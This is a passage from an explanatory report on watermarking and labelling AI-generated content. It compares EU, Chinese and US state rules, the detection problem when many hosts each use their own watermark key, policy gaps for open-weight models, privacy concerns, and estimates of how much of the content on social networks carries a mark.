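| Private person who posts a deepfake | No duty to label it | No duty to label it under this act |
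| Large social network | Encouraged to preserve marks | From 2027, must read and keep marks in standard formats |

### China's labelling rules

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, cover more of the steps between generating content and viewing it. Generating services must put a label in the file's metadata and, for many kinds of content, a label that people can see or hear. Platforms must check uploads for these labels and tell viewers when a post is, or may be, synthetic. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and, if so, check the labelling. People who post synthetic content must declare it, which EU law does not require of private users. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label, or supply tools for doing so. Chinese platforms must also verify their users' identities, which gives the authorities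 a better chance of finding someone who breaks the rules. But the duty to label content when it is generated falls on services offered to the public in mainland China. A person who runs downloaded weights at home provides no such service, and the file has no label unless that person adds one.

### A hundred hosts with a hundred keys

Many people use open-weight models through companies that host them. These companies can be identified and regulated, and each can apply a watermark. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies offering the same open model, each marking the output with its own key. Someone with a suspicious text would then need to consult a hundred detectors. Hof estimates that there are probably hundreds of such companies, although he could not find a reliable count.

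Consulting a hundred detectors takes time and produces more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given human-written text is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, each detector could flag only about one human-written text in 10,000.

With that stricter threshold, the detector would miss more marked texts. In the toy example of 200 tokens with even choices, it would need 127 tokens with a 1 to flag a text, up from 117. It would catch about 41% of marked texts, down from 89%.

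The companies could avoid this by sharing one key, but every company would then have to keep it secret. Hof points out that anyone who obtains a key can work out the smallest changes that remove the watermark, or add the watermark to human-written text. If a hundred companies held the key, a leak would be more likely and would discredit all their watermarks.

Signatories of the EU's code must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Bontcheva and colleagues give them several options:

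- a standard method that passes a query on to the relevant detectors;
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use;
- a shared detection service that any signatory can join;
- another solution that works comparably well.

Passing a query to every detector saves the user time but doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. A signpost solves both problems because only one detector has to run, but anyone who can read a signpost may also find it easier to remove. A shared service could set its thresholds for the whole group. Somebody would have to run it, pay for it and decide whom to admit, and Hof argues that even willing companies need institutions for this. The deadline also doesn't bind a company that hasn't signed, although the Act itself requires interoperability as far as technically feasible.

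### Where policy documents and technology disagree

These texts are more precise than most earlier ones. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, studied 49 documents from the United States and the EU, dated January 2022 to early January 2025. Of these, 43 were bills or laws, only seven of them enacted. The other six included official guidance and an executive order.

Twenty-six of the 43 made AI users responsible for disclosing their use of it, often in political advertising, while 14 put a duty on model providers. A duty on users covers someone with a downloaded model, because it applies whatever tool they used. But it relies on deceivers to disclose their own deception, and authorities would have to watch far more users than providers.

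All the texts that bind providers set requirements for every output, although some outputs, such as a single vowel, cannot carry a watermark. Of the 14 texts that require a hidden mark, only two mention how to detect it, so taken literally, the others would allow a watermark that nobody can detect. Ten mention that marks should be hard to remove, but none addresses whether an attacker could forge them.

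Other requirements could apply to people who have no intention to deceive. Seventeen texts cover any use of AI, which might include spelling correction and the automatic enhancement in phone cameras. Seven forbid removing a disclosure, and only one of those requires an intention to conceal. Someone could break such a rule by accident when compressing a picture, and researchers could break it by testing how well watermarks survive.

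Fábrega and colleagues found mostly unanswered questions about open models. When a company runs a modified version of someone else's model, it is often unclear which of them is responsible for unmarked output. They add that no current watermark for open models is hard to remove, and that it may be impossible to make one that is. They also ask what should happen to models released before a law takes effect.

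The EU's newer guidelines and code address several of these problems. They list edits that need no mark, require detection as well as marking, and make signatories test their marks against forgery. For open models, they place the duty on whoever offers a working system, which leaves home use largely outside the law.

### Privacy, burdens and defaults

Privacy gets little attention in the documents that Fábrega and colleagues studied, although some of the laws require marks to contain personal or sensitive details. Utah's law requires the original creator's name, and Colorado's requires the date and time of creation. By contrast, the European Commission states that marks should show how content was made and that providers should not process information about its creator for this purpose.

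California law separates personal provenance data from data about the device or system, but it does not count the contents of a digital signature as personal. It also requires platforms to keep signatures where they can. If a photographer signs with their own name, the name could therefore stay with the picture wherever it is shared. This is useful for a press agency but dangerous for someone who films police violence.

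The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, told California's senators that AB 853 imposed duties before the tools for complying were widely available, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The association represents companies that would bear the cost, but detectors were missing in August 2026, which suggests that its objection had some merit. Small developers may find compliance hardest, particularly now that California has dropped its threshold of a million users.

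Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, supported the bill. It argued that marks are more useful if cameras add them to real recordings and platforms display them, and that the law would speed up adoption of standards companies were already developing. A law can also change defaults outside its region, as Anthropic's worldwide marking of text shows.

The earlier estimate of coverage on social networks gives a rough idea of what full compliance could add. The table keeps that estimate's middle assumption that 75% of ordinary marks survive until upload, and assumes that 25% of deceivers' marks do.

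| Situation | Ordinary content | Deceivers who use the same generators as everyone else | Deceivers, if one in five uses a generator that marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| Every generator that ordinary users choose marks its output | 49% | 16% | 3% |
| Platforms also label every marked file | 75% | 25% | 5% |

Compulsory marking could more than double the coverage of ordinary content, and it would help with deceivers who use whatever tool is popular. But if most deceivers choose a generator outside the law's reach, perfect compliance by everyone else would raise coverage of the deceivers' pictures by only about two percentage points.
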